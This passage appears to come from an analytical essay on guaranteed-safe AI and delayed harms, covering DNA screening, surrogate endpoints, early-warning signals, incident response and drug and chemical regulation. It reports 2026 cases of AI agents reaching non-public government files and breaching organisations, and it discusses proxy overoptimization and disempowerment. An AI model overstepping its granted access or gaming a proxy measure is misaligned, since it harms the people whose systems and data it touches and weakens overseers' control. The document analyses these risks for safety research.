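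Regulators have also tried to judge sequences by what they do instead of what they resemble, which is closer to Ammann's idea. An earlier American standard was due to make that change on 13 October 2026. Eleven days before the deadline, *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) noted that the promised guidance had not appeared. Under the November policy, NIST will maintain the list and the algorithm used to decide which sequences count as dangerous.

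Screening also needs upkeep. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes a 2025 study in which some AI-redesigned proteins got past screening software in computer tests. The companies then issued fixes.

For guaranteed-safe AI, the size of the remaining gap matters more than whether it is shrinking. Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, wants more than 80% of companies to screen by 2030, and 90% of providers to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If the 90% refers to the companies that screen, a buyer who tried one company at random would meet an effective screen about 72% of the time. That would be a real achievement in public policy, but a 28% chance of failure is far above one in a million, and a determined buyer would not choose at random.

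Even perfect screening of synthetic DNA would leave some probability that someone bypasses it. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, quotes Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, who worries that the policy focuses on synthetic DNA when there are many ways to modify DNA without making it from scratch. In 1979, long before anyone could order a genome, anthrax killed dozens of people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, and investigators later linked it to an accidental release from a military programme. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* describes securing synthesis as closing "a key path" to catastrophe, which is about right. Monrad and colleagues accept that screening may prove less robust than they had hoped, and they are starting a programme on other checkpoints, including automated laboratories and live pathogens.

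### Looking for a precursor in the agency

The agency has no equivalent of a synthesis machine, but officials leave records, and someone could test them. A specification might set limits on any of these:

- how often officials overrule the AI system
- what share of permits they can decide correctly unaided
- how many deliberate mistakes they catch when testers slip some into the advice.

The overruling rate is the easiest to collect and the least useful. Suppose the advice is wrong 10% of the time and officials catch 80% of the errors, so they overrule 8% of recommendations. A year later, they overrule only 1.6%. Either of two changes could explain the drop. The advice may now be wrong only 2% of the time, with officials as careful as before, in which case uncaught errors affect 0.4% of permits. Or the advice may still be wrong 10% of the time, with officials catching only 16% of the errors,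 in which case uncaught errors affect 8.4% of permits.

Testing officials without the AI system is better, provided that the examiners know the right answers. If the examiners only check whether officials agree with the system, officials who learned the job from it will score well by repeating its mistakes. Harm is also possible when scores are high, because officials who could decide 95% of permit applications correctly may not have time to read them, or the system's advice may be wrong for a new kind of application that the test did not include.

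Of these early signs, officials' failure to catch planted mistakes comes closest to something that must happen before harm. Wrong advice can hurt an applicant only if officials let it through. Forbidding a low catch rate therefore blocks that route to harm, but only for the kinds of mistakes that testers thought to plant. It does not prevent harm from officials overruling good advice, or from standards drifting until neither officials nor examiners recognise a bad decision.

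Whether a specification can use an early sign in place of a distant harm depends on the harm. "The agency can no longer do the work unaided" has a good precursor, because it is almost true by definition that the agency keeps this ability as long as enough of its officials pass a realistic test. But applicants can suffer from bad decisions without any of the listed precursors happening first.

### Treating the proxy instead of the patient

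Doctors have a lot of experience with this problem. Clinical trials can measure a *surrogate endpoint* in place of the outcome patients care about, such as blood pressure in place of strokes. This lets a trial finish in months instead of years, and regulators sometimes approve drugs conditionally based on a surrogate endpoint.

Ross Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict test. Write Z for the treatment, S for the surrogate and T for the true outcome. Besides requiring that S predict T, the test requires

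P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

Once we know the surrogate, knowing which treatment the patient had must not help us predict the outcome any better. The surrogate has to reflect the treatment's whole effect on the outcome, including the effect of its side effects, so a good correlation between the surrogate and the outcome is not nearly enough.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is the best-known case of a surrogate that failed. After a heart attack, people with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs suppressed the extra beats, and many doctors prescribed them, reasonably expecting them to save lives. Patients in the trial first took the drugs in an open-label phase. Only those whose extra beats responded were then randomly assigned to continue the drug or take a placebo. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) reported the deaths over an average of ten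 months for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide.

| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Causes unrelated to the heart | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs suppressed the mild irregular beats but apparently provoked fatal ones. These deaths count as bypasses in the bound, so treating the precursor raised the bypass probability. A verifier that checked only for extra beats would have rated the drugs above no treatment.

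### When both links look favourable

An action can improve the proxy without improving the outcome, even when a better proxy goes with a better outcome. Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for Surrogate End Points*, called this the *surrogate paradox*. Tyler VanderWeele (2013) listed three ways it can happen. The action may affect the outcome by another path, as the heart drugs presumably did. Something else may cause both the proxy and the outcome, so that changing the proxy doesn't change the outcome. Or the action may improve the proxy in people for whom improving it doesn't help.

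The last of these is the least obvious. Suppose the agency worries about its low overruling rate and sets a monthly target. Half of its 100 officials are experienced and half are new. Every ten extra overrulings by an experienced official prevent six mistakes, while every ten by a new official cause two. Averaged over all officials, ten extra overrulings prevent two mistakes, so raising the proxy appears to improve the outcome.

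The experienced officials already meet the target and change nothing. Each new official overrules ten more recommendations a month. The average number of overrulings rises by five, so the link from action to proxy also looks good, but the agency makes 100 more mistakes a month.

### Predicting nine years from eighteen months

A single measurement rarely captures the whole effect of an intervention, but several together might. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang, 2019) combines many short-term outcomes into one prediction of the long-term outcome. It fits the prediction on older data that includes both the short-term and long-term outcomes, then compares the average prediction for the treated and untreated groups in a new experiment.

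In a test on a job-training programme in California, the method could have estimated the programme's effect on average employment over nine years from only the first year and a half of employment data, with standard errors 35% smaller than those from waiting the full nine years. This is among the most encouraging results for anyone who needs to draw long-horizon conclusions from short-horizon data.

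The method makes three assumptions:

- The treated and untreated groups are comparable, for instance because the researchers assigned people at random.
- The short-term outcomes together satisfy Prentice's condition.
- The short-term outcomes predict the long-term one in the new experiment just as they did in the older data.

The agency could meet the assumption about comparable groups by giving the AI system to randomly chosen offices. The assumption about older data is much harder to meet. In the past, an office that decided permits quickly and accurately probably had experienced staff, which was a good sign for the next nine years. An office with an AI system can be just as fast and accurate while its staff forget how to do the work, and the agency would still expect it to do well if it relied on the older data.

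The index also estimates an average effect, whereas a safety specification limits the risk of a rare harm. If the AI system adds a one in 1,000 chance of disaster in a way that none of the short-term measures reflect, the index will miss it, and the estimate will look just as precise. Fitting an index for the laboratory would also require data from past outbreaks.

### Optimising against a precursor

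The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control, which is now known as *Goodhart's law*. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates several mechanisms by which this happens, some much worse than others.

The mildest of these is luck. If the agency picks the best of twenty training courses by test score, and half the variation in scores is due to chance, the winner's true advantage will on average be half its measured advantage. The agency still ends up with a better course than most.

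Optimising harder for a proxy can make the true result worse. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) treated one AI model's scores as the true measure of answer quality and trained other models, the proxies, to imitate those scores. They then selected answers that a proxy rated highly. As they selected more strongly for proxy scores, the true score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

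CAST's design also selected, to some extent, for a strong effect on the proxy but not for survival. The organisers chose drugs that had suppressed extra beats well in a pilot study, and then kept the patients in whom suppression worked best.

Operators cannot simply reuse a bypass probability that was estimated before the precursor specification existed. Suppose people look at how outbreaks have started and conclude that 99% of the risk involves an organism outside sealed storage. Once the specification forbids that, the AI system's search may favour productive plans that are dangerous by another route, much as it favoured plans whose harm fell outside the window.

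Operators can keep some measurements out of the AI system's objective and the verifier's checks, and use them only to test whether the precursor still predicts the harm as it used to. For the agency, this might be an occasional audit of old permits by outsiders. This works only while the audit stays separate, because if operators reject plans until the audit looks good, they are optimising against the audit too.

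### Statistical warnings of a tipping point

What if nobody can name a precursor? Some systems give a general warning before they collapse. Scheffer and colleagues (2009), in *Early-Warning Signals for Critical Transitions*, describe *critical slowing down*, in which a system close to certain kinds of tipping point takes longer and longer to recover from small disturbances. A simple model is

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + noise

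where x is the distance from normal and a is the share of a disturbance that remains after one step. If x is the agency's backlog of permits and a step is a week, a = 0.5 means that half of any extra backlog is gone after one week. At a = 0.9 this takes between six and seven weeks. The variance of x is proportional to 1/(1 − a²), so it nearly quadruples between the two. A monitor can look for a rise in either number without knowing what is causing the trouble.

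An experiment supports this. Carpenter and colleagues (2011) gradually added predatory fish to a lake to upset its food web, and used a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signals appeared more than a year before the change was complete.

Natural records are less convincing. Researchers often look for signals in systems they already know collapsed, which can produce false alarms. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) simulated systems that collapsed purely by chance, and the usual statistics too often indicated an approaching tipping point when there was none. Abrupt changes can also come without warning. Ditlevsen and Johnsen (2010) studied abrupt warmings in Greenland's ice-age climate and concluded that random fluctuations had triggered them, in which case no slowing down would have come first.

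If collapse is rare, false alarms would far outnumber true ones. Suppose 1,000 agencies use such a monitor and ten of them are approaching a tipping point. If the monitor catches eight of the ten and gives a false alarm at one in ten of the others, it raises 107 alarms, of which 99 are false. That might be tolerable if each alarm led only to a test of officials' unaided work, but the alarms would be a poor reason to shut down 107 AI systems. Short records make the monitor less reliable. With one year of weekly data, an estimate of a could easily be off by 0.2 in either direction if the true value is 0.5.

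There would probably be no such warning before the laboratory's outbreak, because a single release is sudden rather than a gradual loss of stability. The agency is a better candidate, but the AI system interferes with the measurement there. If it clears every backlog within a day, the backlog hardly varies and returns to normal almost at once, no matter how few officials could still clear it themselves.

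## Relying on society to detect and respond

If something dangerous gets out even though the laboratory's certificates are all correct and none of the forbidden precursors occurred, doctors might still notice the first patients, and health authorities might still contain the disease. Relying on this to some extent is reasonable, since people contained outbreaks long before AI existed. But the safety argument then depends partly on society's response, so evidence that society would detect and contain the disease is as necessary as evidence that the verifier works.

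For the laboratory, the assumption might be that if the AI system contributes to an outbreak, there is at least a 90% chance that health authorities will have isolated everyone infected by day 20. In the earlier example, that was when cases reached about 100 and became too many to contain. The assumption enters the calculation like this:

P(uncontained outbreak) = P(outbreak) × P(society fails to contain it in time | outbreak)

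If the certificates and other safeguards leave a one in a thousand chance of an outbreak, society has to detect and respond to it successfully 90% of the time to bring the total risk down to one in ten thousand, the limit in Dalrymple's example. If they leave a one in a hundred chance, society has to succeed 99% of the time.

Someone has to notice that something is wrong, investigators have to trace it to the AI system, an authority has to decide to act, and the action has to work. If each step has a 90% chance of succeeding once the previous steps have succeeded, the whole chain succeeds only 66% of the time. For the chain to succeed 90% of the time, each step would need a success rate above 97%. All four steps also have to be completed before the point of no return.

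Society can respond to some harms without completing every step. Doctors can isolate patients without knowing that an AI system was involved, although tracing the disease would help to stop the laboratory from doing the same thing next month. Attribution matters more in the agency example, because nobody there will rely less on the AI system's advice unless they think the advice is the problem.

### What a lost week costs

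The hypothetical disease doubles every three days, so after t days about 2^(t/3) people have caught it. The table shows the number of people infected if the response stops the spread completely on a given day.

| Day the spread stops | People infected |
|---|---|
| 15 | 32 |
| 20 | 100 |
| 30 | 1,000 |
| 37 | 5,200 |
| 44 | 26,000 |
| 51 | 131,000 |

A week's delay at any step multiplies the total by five, and a weekend's delay adds 59%. A hospital that takes a week to report its first patients therefore does as much damage as a minister who takes a week to sign an order.

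This makes average response times misleading. Suppose society stops half of such outbreaks on day 15 and the other half on day 45. The average is day 30, and an outbreak stopped then would have about 1,000 infections. But the average number of infections is about 16,400, nearly all from the slow half. A safety argument therefore requires an estimate of how often the response is very late, and a handful of past outbreaks provides little evidence about that.

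### How quickly people notice outbreaks

Frieden and colleagues (2021) proposed a target called *7-1-7*, under which a country should detect an outbreak within seven days of its emergence, notify the public health authorities within one more day, and complete the early response within another seven. If the early response worked, a country that met the target would stop the hypothetical disease on day 15, at 32 cases.

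Bochner and colleagues (2023) compared 41 public health events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda with this target. Authorities met the deadline for detection in 54% of the events, for notification in 71% and for completing the early response in 49%. Only 27% met all three deadlines, which is far below 90% even allowing for the small sample and for events that may have missed a deadline by a day or two but still finished by day 20.

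Detection can take much longer when nobody expects the disease. The West African Ebola epidemic probably began with a small child who died in Guinea in December 2013, but local health services didn't alert the ministry of health until March 2014. Ebola spreads fairly slowly, whereas a disease whose cases doubled every three days would pass ten million cases in ten weeks.

The best evidence that society can detect and stop a new disease is the response to severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), which appeared in southern China in November 2002 and spread to more than two dozen countries. Health authorities ended the epidemic by July 2003, after about 8,000 cases and without a vaccine. Isolating patients worked largely because people with SARS were most infectious after they became ill. It would not work for the hypothetical disease, which spreads for 60 days without symptoms, so health authorities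 would have to detect it through blood tests or the genetic sampling that Ammann proposes.

### How quickly people noticed AI incidents in 2026

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending gained access to non-public files on a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a timeline based on emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

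| Date in Australia | Days since the breach | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | 0 | The agent reaches the files |
| 12 August | 54 | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date |
| 10 September | 83 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | 84 | The agency's staff notice the email |
| 15 September | 88 | Staff confirm the vulnerability and take the website offline |
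| 19 September | 92 | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute hear of it |
| 24 September | 97 | The public hears of it |

Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* counts one more day before the email because it uses the US date of the breach, 18 June.

OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach, in a retrospective review of billions of agent runs, and then about another month to report it. It emailed the report to a public inbox that government staff checked once a day. Staff took the website offline the same day they confirmed the problem, so nearly all of the delay came before anyone in government knew about it.

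The government's own systems had not detected the breach, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that investigators would look into why. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. Australia was relying on the developer to tell it about the breach, apparently without having decided to.

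OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, so the delay may have done little harm. But in the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the incident, a disease whose cases doubled every three days would have spread from one person to about 262,000.

Other lags that year varied widely. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic had disclosed that its Claude models had breached three organisations in tests dating back to April, so the oldest breach had gone undisclosed for three to four months. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, was attacked on 11–13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. The attack involved hundreds of agents, which may have made it easier to notice than one agent reading a few files.

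These figures probably understate the typical lag, because they include only detected incidents. A breach from June that nobody has found by December already has a longer lag than any of those above, but it isn't in the data. By the time of Kwon's hearing, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents and was still searching about 50 petabytes of records for others.

Lags may also shrink with experience. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had waited because it wanted more facts, and had since learned that it is better to share partial information early. But computer breaches are a favourable case, since developers keep records of what their agents did. There may be no similar record of a colleague reading the laboratory's result in month five.

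### What a reporting deadline would change

OpenAI could choose whether to tell Australia about the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in November that AI companies would have to report such incidents and that a new regulator would be able to impose large penalties, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The government plans to introduce the bill in 2027. The recommendation it accepted is weaker than the announcement, because officials are only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The recommendation creates no duty and has no start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

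Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Medicare breach might not have qualified, because the law focuses on death, injury and catastrophic risk. The European Union requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. Its voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed, sets deadlines of two to 15 days depending on the harm.

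These deadlines run from the day the company learns of an incident. If OpenAI learned of the Medicare breach on 12 August (day 54), a 15-day limit would have brought the email forward from day 83 to day 69, and immediate reporting would have brought it forward to day 54. No reporting deadline could have made it any earlier, because OpenAI would not yet have known about the breach. Similarly, when the laboratory's AI system approves its dangerous step on day 2, nobody knows that an incident has occurred, so no deadline starts.

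People also miss reporting deadlines. Services Australia has to report serious breaches of personal data to the privacy regulator, but an audit found that it had reported 117 of 165 such breaches 50 or more days after becoming aware of them (iTnews, *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*). Between July 2019 and June 2025, it processed only 27% of confirmed breaches within the required time, although its performance improved later in 2025 (IDM, *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work*). A safety argument should use measured reporting times like these instead of legal deadlines.

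### From a signal to an effective response

Tracing a harm to its source can take far longer than noticing it. Soviet officials blamed the 1979 anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk on contaminated meat, and outside scientists could not investigate there until the early 1990s. AI may make harms harder to trace. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) warn in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that AI's role in causing harm is often much more indirect and diffuse than that of smoking or climate change. When the agency grants a bad permit, an investigator would have to work out whether the AI's advice was wrong, whether the official should have caught the error, and whether the official would have made the same mistake without the AI.

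Even a clear signal with a known cause may not lead to a quick decision. Bernardi and colleagues note that it took decades to act against smoking after its effects were widely understood. Robodebt is a closer parallel to the agency case. Under this scheme, the department that is now Services Australia used automated income averaging to claim debts from welfare recipients. Newspapers were reporting wrong debts by January 2017, but the government didn't stop relying on averaging alone until November 2019, nearly three years later, even though victims were complaining loudly and the system responsible was well known.

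The response can also do damage. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) argues that society needs to prepare for harm from its own emergency measures, such as shutting down critical infrastructure to contain an AI system. It adds that there is very little research on managing loss-of-control incidents because many people assumed they would be unmanageable. Shutting down the AI system itself is sometimes impossible. If a developer has published a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone may have a copy and nobody can recall them all.

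### The case for relying on society

Bernardi and colleagues make the main argument for relying more on society. They distinguish measures that change what AI systems can do, or who can use them, from *societal adaptation*, which reduces the harm from AI that is already in circulation. Guaranteed-safe AI belongs mostly to the first kind. Such measures become harder to enforce as AI gets cheaper, because more people can build a dangerous system. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model that cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the cost. Better hospitals help in an outbreak regardless of who caused it, whereas a verifier protects people only from systems whose operators use one.

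Adaptation can take effect at several points. *Avoidance* makes a harmful use of AI harder, *defence* stops the use from causing its initial harm, and *remedy* limits what follows. Applied to the two running cases, it might look like this:

| | Laboratory | Agency |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | DNA suppliers screen orders | The law limits automation of high-stakes decisions |
| Defence | Staff quarantine after any exposure | Auditors check advice before officials act on it |
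| Remedy | Health authorities trace contacts and use stockpiled medicines | The agency reverses bad decisions and removes the AI system |

Most of the measures in this table work even if nobody notices an outbreak or a wave of bad permits. That is an advantage over relying on people to detect a signal, attribute it, decide what to do and respond. It may also be easier to show that a ventilation system works than that a minister will act quickly. If better ventilation lengthened a respiratory disease's doubling time from three days to four, cases would reach 100 on day 27 instead of day 20, giving health authorities another week. The number of cases on day 30 would fall from about 1,000 to about 180.

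But Bernardi and colleagues offer adaptation only as a complement to controls on AI, and they make no claims about how well their suggested measures work. They also warn that adaptation may come too late if a harm becomes irreversible while society is still reacting, which is the case that matters for delayed harm.

There is little evidence that the measures work. Organisations have practised responding to cyberattacks for years, but hardly anyone has tested most other measures against harms from AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls incident response and resilience necessary, particularly where prevention is difficult, but notes gaps in putting incident response into practice. It suggests learning from smaller harms before greater risks arrive. That is sensible for cyberattacks, which are frequent enough to learn from, but much harder for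 pandemics. Spending is also modest. The UK's AI Security Institute has awarded up to £4 million in grants for protecting societal systems, while private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024.

### ARIA's change of direction

ARIA, the main public funder of guaranteed-safe AI, has moved towards societal resilience. It originally planned to demonstrate AI working under mathematical guarantees in important industries, and so build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a *gatekeeper*, a verifier that every output has to pass. Ammann's 2026 thesis gives two reasons for the change. AI advanced faster than the programme had expected, so it moved £18 million from training specialised AI systems to building general verification tools. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers had also become "less likely", so the programme would concentrate on making society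 more resilient.

ARIA's programme page is blunter about the effect of faster progress, saying that events have falsified the hypothesis that dangerous dual-use AI might not become openly available. If other people can use a similar AI system without a gatekeeper, a gatekeeper at one laboratory is still worth having, but a certificate for that laboratory covers a smaller share of the total risk.

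ARIA's thesis uses "resilience" more narrowly than to mean a society that notices harm and responds to it. It mainly covers software, hardware and infrastructure that come with proofs, starting with cybersecurity. There is good evidence that this can work. In an earlier American programme, formally verified components withstood sustained attack by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. If the Medicare website had run on software proven to let outsiders read only the public files, the agent would probably have failed, and it would have mattered much less that nobody was watching.

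This is defence in Bernardi and colleagues' sense. Its guarantees suit short windows well because a program either gives an outsider access or doesn't. It neither helps doctors recognise a new disease nor keeps the agency's officials in practice. ARIA's change of direction is therefore weak evidence that society can be relied on to detect and respond to delayed harm, and better evidence that the people best placed to build gatekeepers no longer expect everyone to use them.

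### When the harm weakens the response

The calculation at the start treated society's success rate as fixed, but for some harms the rate falls as the harm grows. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), which Ammann co-authored, argues that even steady, undramatic progress in AI could leave people permanently unable to influence their economies, cultures and governments.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies need workers and customers. Voting and consumer choice also matter, but Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence explains much of why institutions serve people, and that we overlook it because it has always been there. Some states that live on oil revenue are less responsive to their citizens, and a state that lived on taxes from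 AI companies might become less responsive too. Competition would push institutions in this direction even if nobody wanted it, because those that kept people in charge would lose to those that didn't.

This could damage every step of society's response:

- The signal is weak because growth, crime figures and public services may all improve while people lose influence.
- Attribution is difficult because no single AI system or decision is responsible.
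- Decisions suffer because the politicians who would have to act take advice from AI systems, and reviewing that advice may require yet more AI.
- Protests and strikes lose force when a government or employer no longer needs the people taking part.

In the agency example, suppose the operators base their safety argument on a 90% chance that outside inspectors will notice within a year if officials stop checking the advice. That may be a fair estimate when the AI system is new. Five years later, the inspectors may be using the same system to choose which files to read, and there may be fewer of them because the agency's results look so good. If their chance of noticing has fallen to 30%, they are seven times as likely to miss the failure as the operators assumed, and the agency's records might not show the change.

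Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios like this leave out most of what societies do. They include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the slide towards catastrophe, and they show no serious opposition to it. Jedlička thinks people would interpret what was happening, organise against it and fight over it, possibly before the most advanced AI had arrived. The Medicare breach partly fits this view, since it led to a parliamentary inquiry, a government review and plans for a regulator within five months.

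Jedlička is probably right that people would not stay passive. But a safety argument needs their opposition to be effective and to come before the point of no return, and Jedlička also expects such conflicts to branch, reverse and jump in ways that are hard to forecast. The five-month response also followed a breach that a company had admitted in writing. But Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss that nobody reports, and they concede that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it.

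Operators can address the narrower problem of inspectors who weaken along with the agency. They can have the inspectors take the same planted-error test as the officials, without the AI system's help, and refuse to renew the system's certificate if the inspectors catch too few errors. Operators would then be measuring the ability of at least one group in society to detect errors, rather than assuming it.

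## How drug, chemical and environmental regulation handles delayed harm

Long before anyone proposed certificates for AI, governments had to decide whether to allow products that might cause harm years later. Some advocates take the regulation of medicines as their model. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and one of Dalrymple's co-authors, said that artificial general intelligence without at least quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as it is illegal in the United States to sell a drug with no bound on how many people will have bad side effects. The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, also proposes bounds on AI risk modelled on those for aircraft, nuclear plants and medicines.

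In the same talk, Tegmark asked for something much stronger, AI that could not cause certain harms without breaking the laws of physics. Drug regulators ask only for fairly loose bounds, which get looser the later the harm appears.

### What a drug trial rules out

The usual standard for long-term medicines is ICH E1, a guideline that regulators and drug companies in Europe, Japan and the United States agreed on in the 1990s. The European Medicines Agency's *Population Exposure* (1995) sets out the guideline, which covers drugs that people take for more than six months for non-life-threatening conditions. Before approval, a company should normally have given the drug to about 1,500 people, including 300 to 600 for six months and 100 for a year.

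Suppose none of them suffers a particular side effect. The table shows the highest rate at which the drug could still be causing it, at 95% confidence.

| Time on the drug | Patients | Highest rate consistent with no cases |
|---|---|---|
| Any length, often short | 1,500 | 1 in 500 |
| Six months | 300 | 1 in 100 |
| One year | 100 | 3 in 100 |
| Three years | None required | No limit |

If a drug seriously harmed one in 1,000 people during their first year, a trial of 100 people would have a 90% chance of missing it. If a million people then took the drug, it would harm about 1,000 of them. Showing that the one-year risk was below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 patients, for the same reason that showing the same limit for laboratories would take 30,000 laboratory-years.

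Regulators accept such small numbers partly because most known drug side effects first appear within a few months. Nobody has comparable experience of how soon harms from AI systems appear. ICH E1 also calls for longer or larger trials if there is a specific reason to expect late harm, such as results in animals or problems with a related drug, but this helps only with harms that somebody already suspects.

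*Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines* (Duijnhoven, Straus and colleagues, 2013) covers the 200 new medicines that the European Union approved between 2000 and 2010. Companies had tested a median of 1,708 people per medicine, excluding drugs for rare diseases. Of 84 medicines for long-term use, 67 met the one-year standard. The public reports on ten of the other 17 didn't give the number of patients treated for a year. Duijnhoven and colleagues think the standard is too low and would prefer 1,000 to 1,500 long-term patients. If a harm didn't occur in any of 1,000 patients, the bound on its rate would be about one in 330.

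Even that would miss a modest increase in a common illness. In 2007, an analysis of trials of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone suggested that it caused about 15 extra heart attacks per 10,000 patients, on top of the 36 expected without it. Duijnhoven and colleagues calculate that a trial would need about 30,000 people in each group to detect this increase. European regulators suspended the drug. American regulators restricted it, then lifted most of the restrictions in 2013 after a large trial was re-examined. Six more years of evidence on a widely used drug had not settled whether it caused heart attacks.

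### Permission now, proof later

Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to grant *accelerated approval* to drugs for serious illnesses. The company only needs to show that the drug affects a surrogate endpoint, such as tumour size, that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The company then has to run a *confirmatory trial* to test whether patients do benefit.

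A drug that improves a surrogate measure often doesn't help patients live longer or better, or nobody can show that it does. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) followed 46 accelerated approvals granted from 2013 to 2017. Confirmatory trials showed longer survival or better quality of life for 20 of them, but the FDA converted 29 to regular approval, sometimes on the basis of another surrogate.

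Withdrawal can be slow even when the trial result is clear. The FDA granted accelerated approval in 2011 to Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth. The confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, and the FDA took the drug off the market in 2023. A law passed in December 2022 lets the FDA require the confirmatory trial to be under way before approval and gives it a faster way to withdraw a drug.

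Accelerated approval postpones proof of benefit, which makes sense for patients who might die while waiting. It is a poor precedent for postponing proof that something won't cause an outbreak. But guaranteed-safe AI has a better default, because an AI system loses its permission when the certificate expires, whereas Makena stayed on sale until officials acted.

### Fifteen years of follow-up

Some gene therapies insert new genes into a patient's chromosomes, where they may disturb other genes and eventually cause cancer. The FDA recommends that companies follow these patients for up to 15 years, with a doctor examining them at least once a year for the first five. After that, a yearly phone call or questionnaire may be enough.

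Longer follow-up has found harms that a one-year trial would have missed. *Hematologic Cancer after Gene Therapy for Cerebral Adrenoleukodystrophy* (Duncan et al., 2024) reported on 67 boys who had received a gene therapy for this fatal brain disease. Seven developed blood cancers, the first after 14 months and the last after 92. The FDA already knew of some of the cases when it approved the therapy in 2022, but it did so because the disease is so severe. In 2025 it limited the therapy to boys without a suitable matched donor for a conventional transplant.

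Follow-up can't remove the inserted genes, but it can still help the treated boys, because doctors know who they are and can test their blood. It also protects boys who have not yet had the treatment. If the laboratory's dangerous step leads to an outbreak, follow-up might help the operators of the next laboratory, but no one will have a list of the people the outbreak infected.

### Restricting a property instead of an injury

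Chemical regulators can act before anyone knows what harm a substance will cause. They can restrict substances that stay in the environment for a long time and build up in living things, because any harm these turned out to cause would take years to undo.

Under European Union law, a substance is *very persistent* if its half-life is more than 60 days in water or 180 days in soil or sediment. It is *very bioaccumulative* if its concentration in fish or other water animals is more than 5,000 times that in the surrounding water. Regulators can list a substance that meets both tests as of very high concern without showing that it is toxic. Companies may then need permission to use it.

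The Stockholm Convention, a 2001 treaty on persistent pollutants, uses similar numbers but also requires evidence that the substance travels long distances and could do damage. Listing a chemical therefore depends partly on predicting harm, though governments can act without full scientific certainty. The treaty now covers more than 30 chemicals or groups of chemicals.

A chemical's half-life determines how long it remains after releases stop. If a factory stops releasing a chemical with a half-life of 60 days, 1.5% of what it released is left a year later. With a half-life of ten years, 93% is left. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, which draws together the case studies in the first volume of *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), argues that screening out persistent, accumulating chemicals would make future surprises smaller and less serious. This is a more modest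 and believable claim than saying that screening would prevent surprises altogether.

### Two failures and a partial success

The agency's two volumes tell the histories of many delayed harms. Three of them are especially close to the problem of short windows.

| | Diethylstilbestrol (DES) | Leaded petrol | Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First use | 1940s, to prevent miscarriage | 1923 | About 1930, in refrigerators |
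| First warning | 1938, tumours in animals | 1922, before it went on sale | 1974, a chemical mechanism |
| Proof | 1971, a rare cancer in patients' daughters | 1960s and 1970s | 1985, the ozone hole, with the cause confirmed soon after |
| Action | From 1971, warnings and bans | From 1973, cuts in the United States, and later in Europe | 1978, first bans on spray cans; 1987, the Montreal Protocol |
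| Remaining damage | Cancers and infertility in people whose mothers took it | Lead in soil, and lasting harm to children's brains | An ozone layer that should recover around 2050–2060 |

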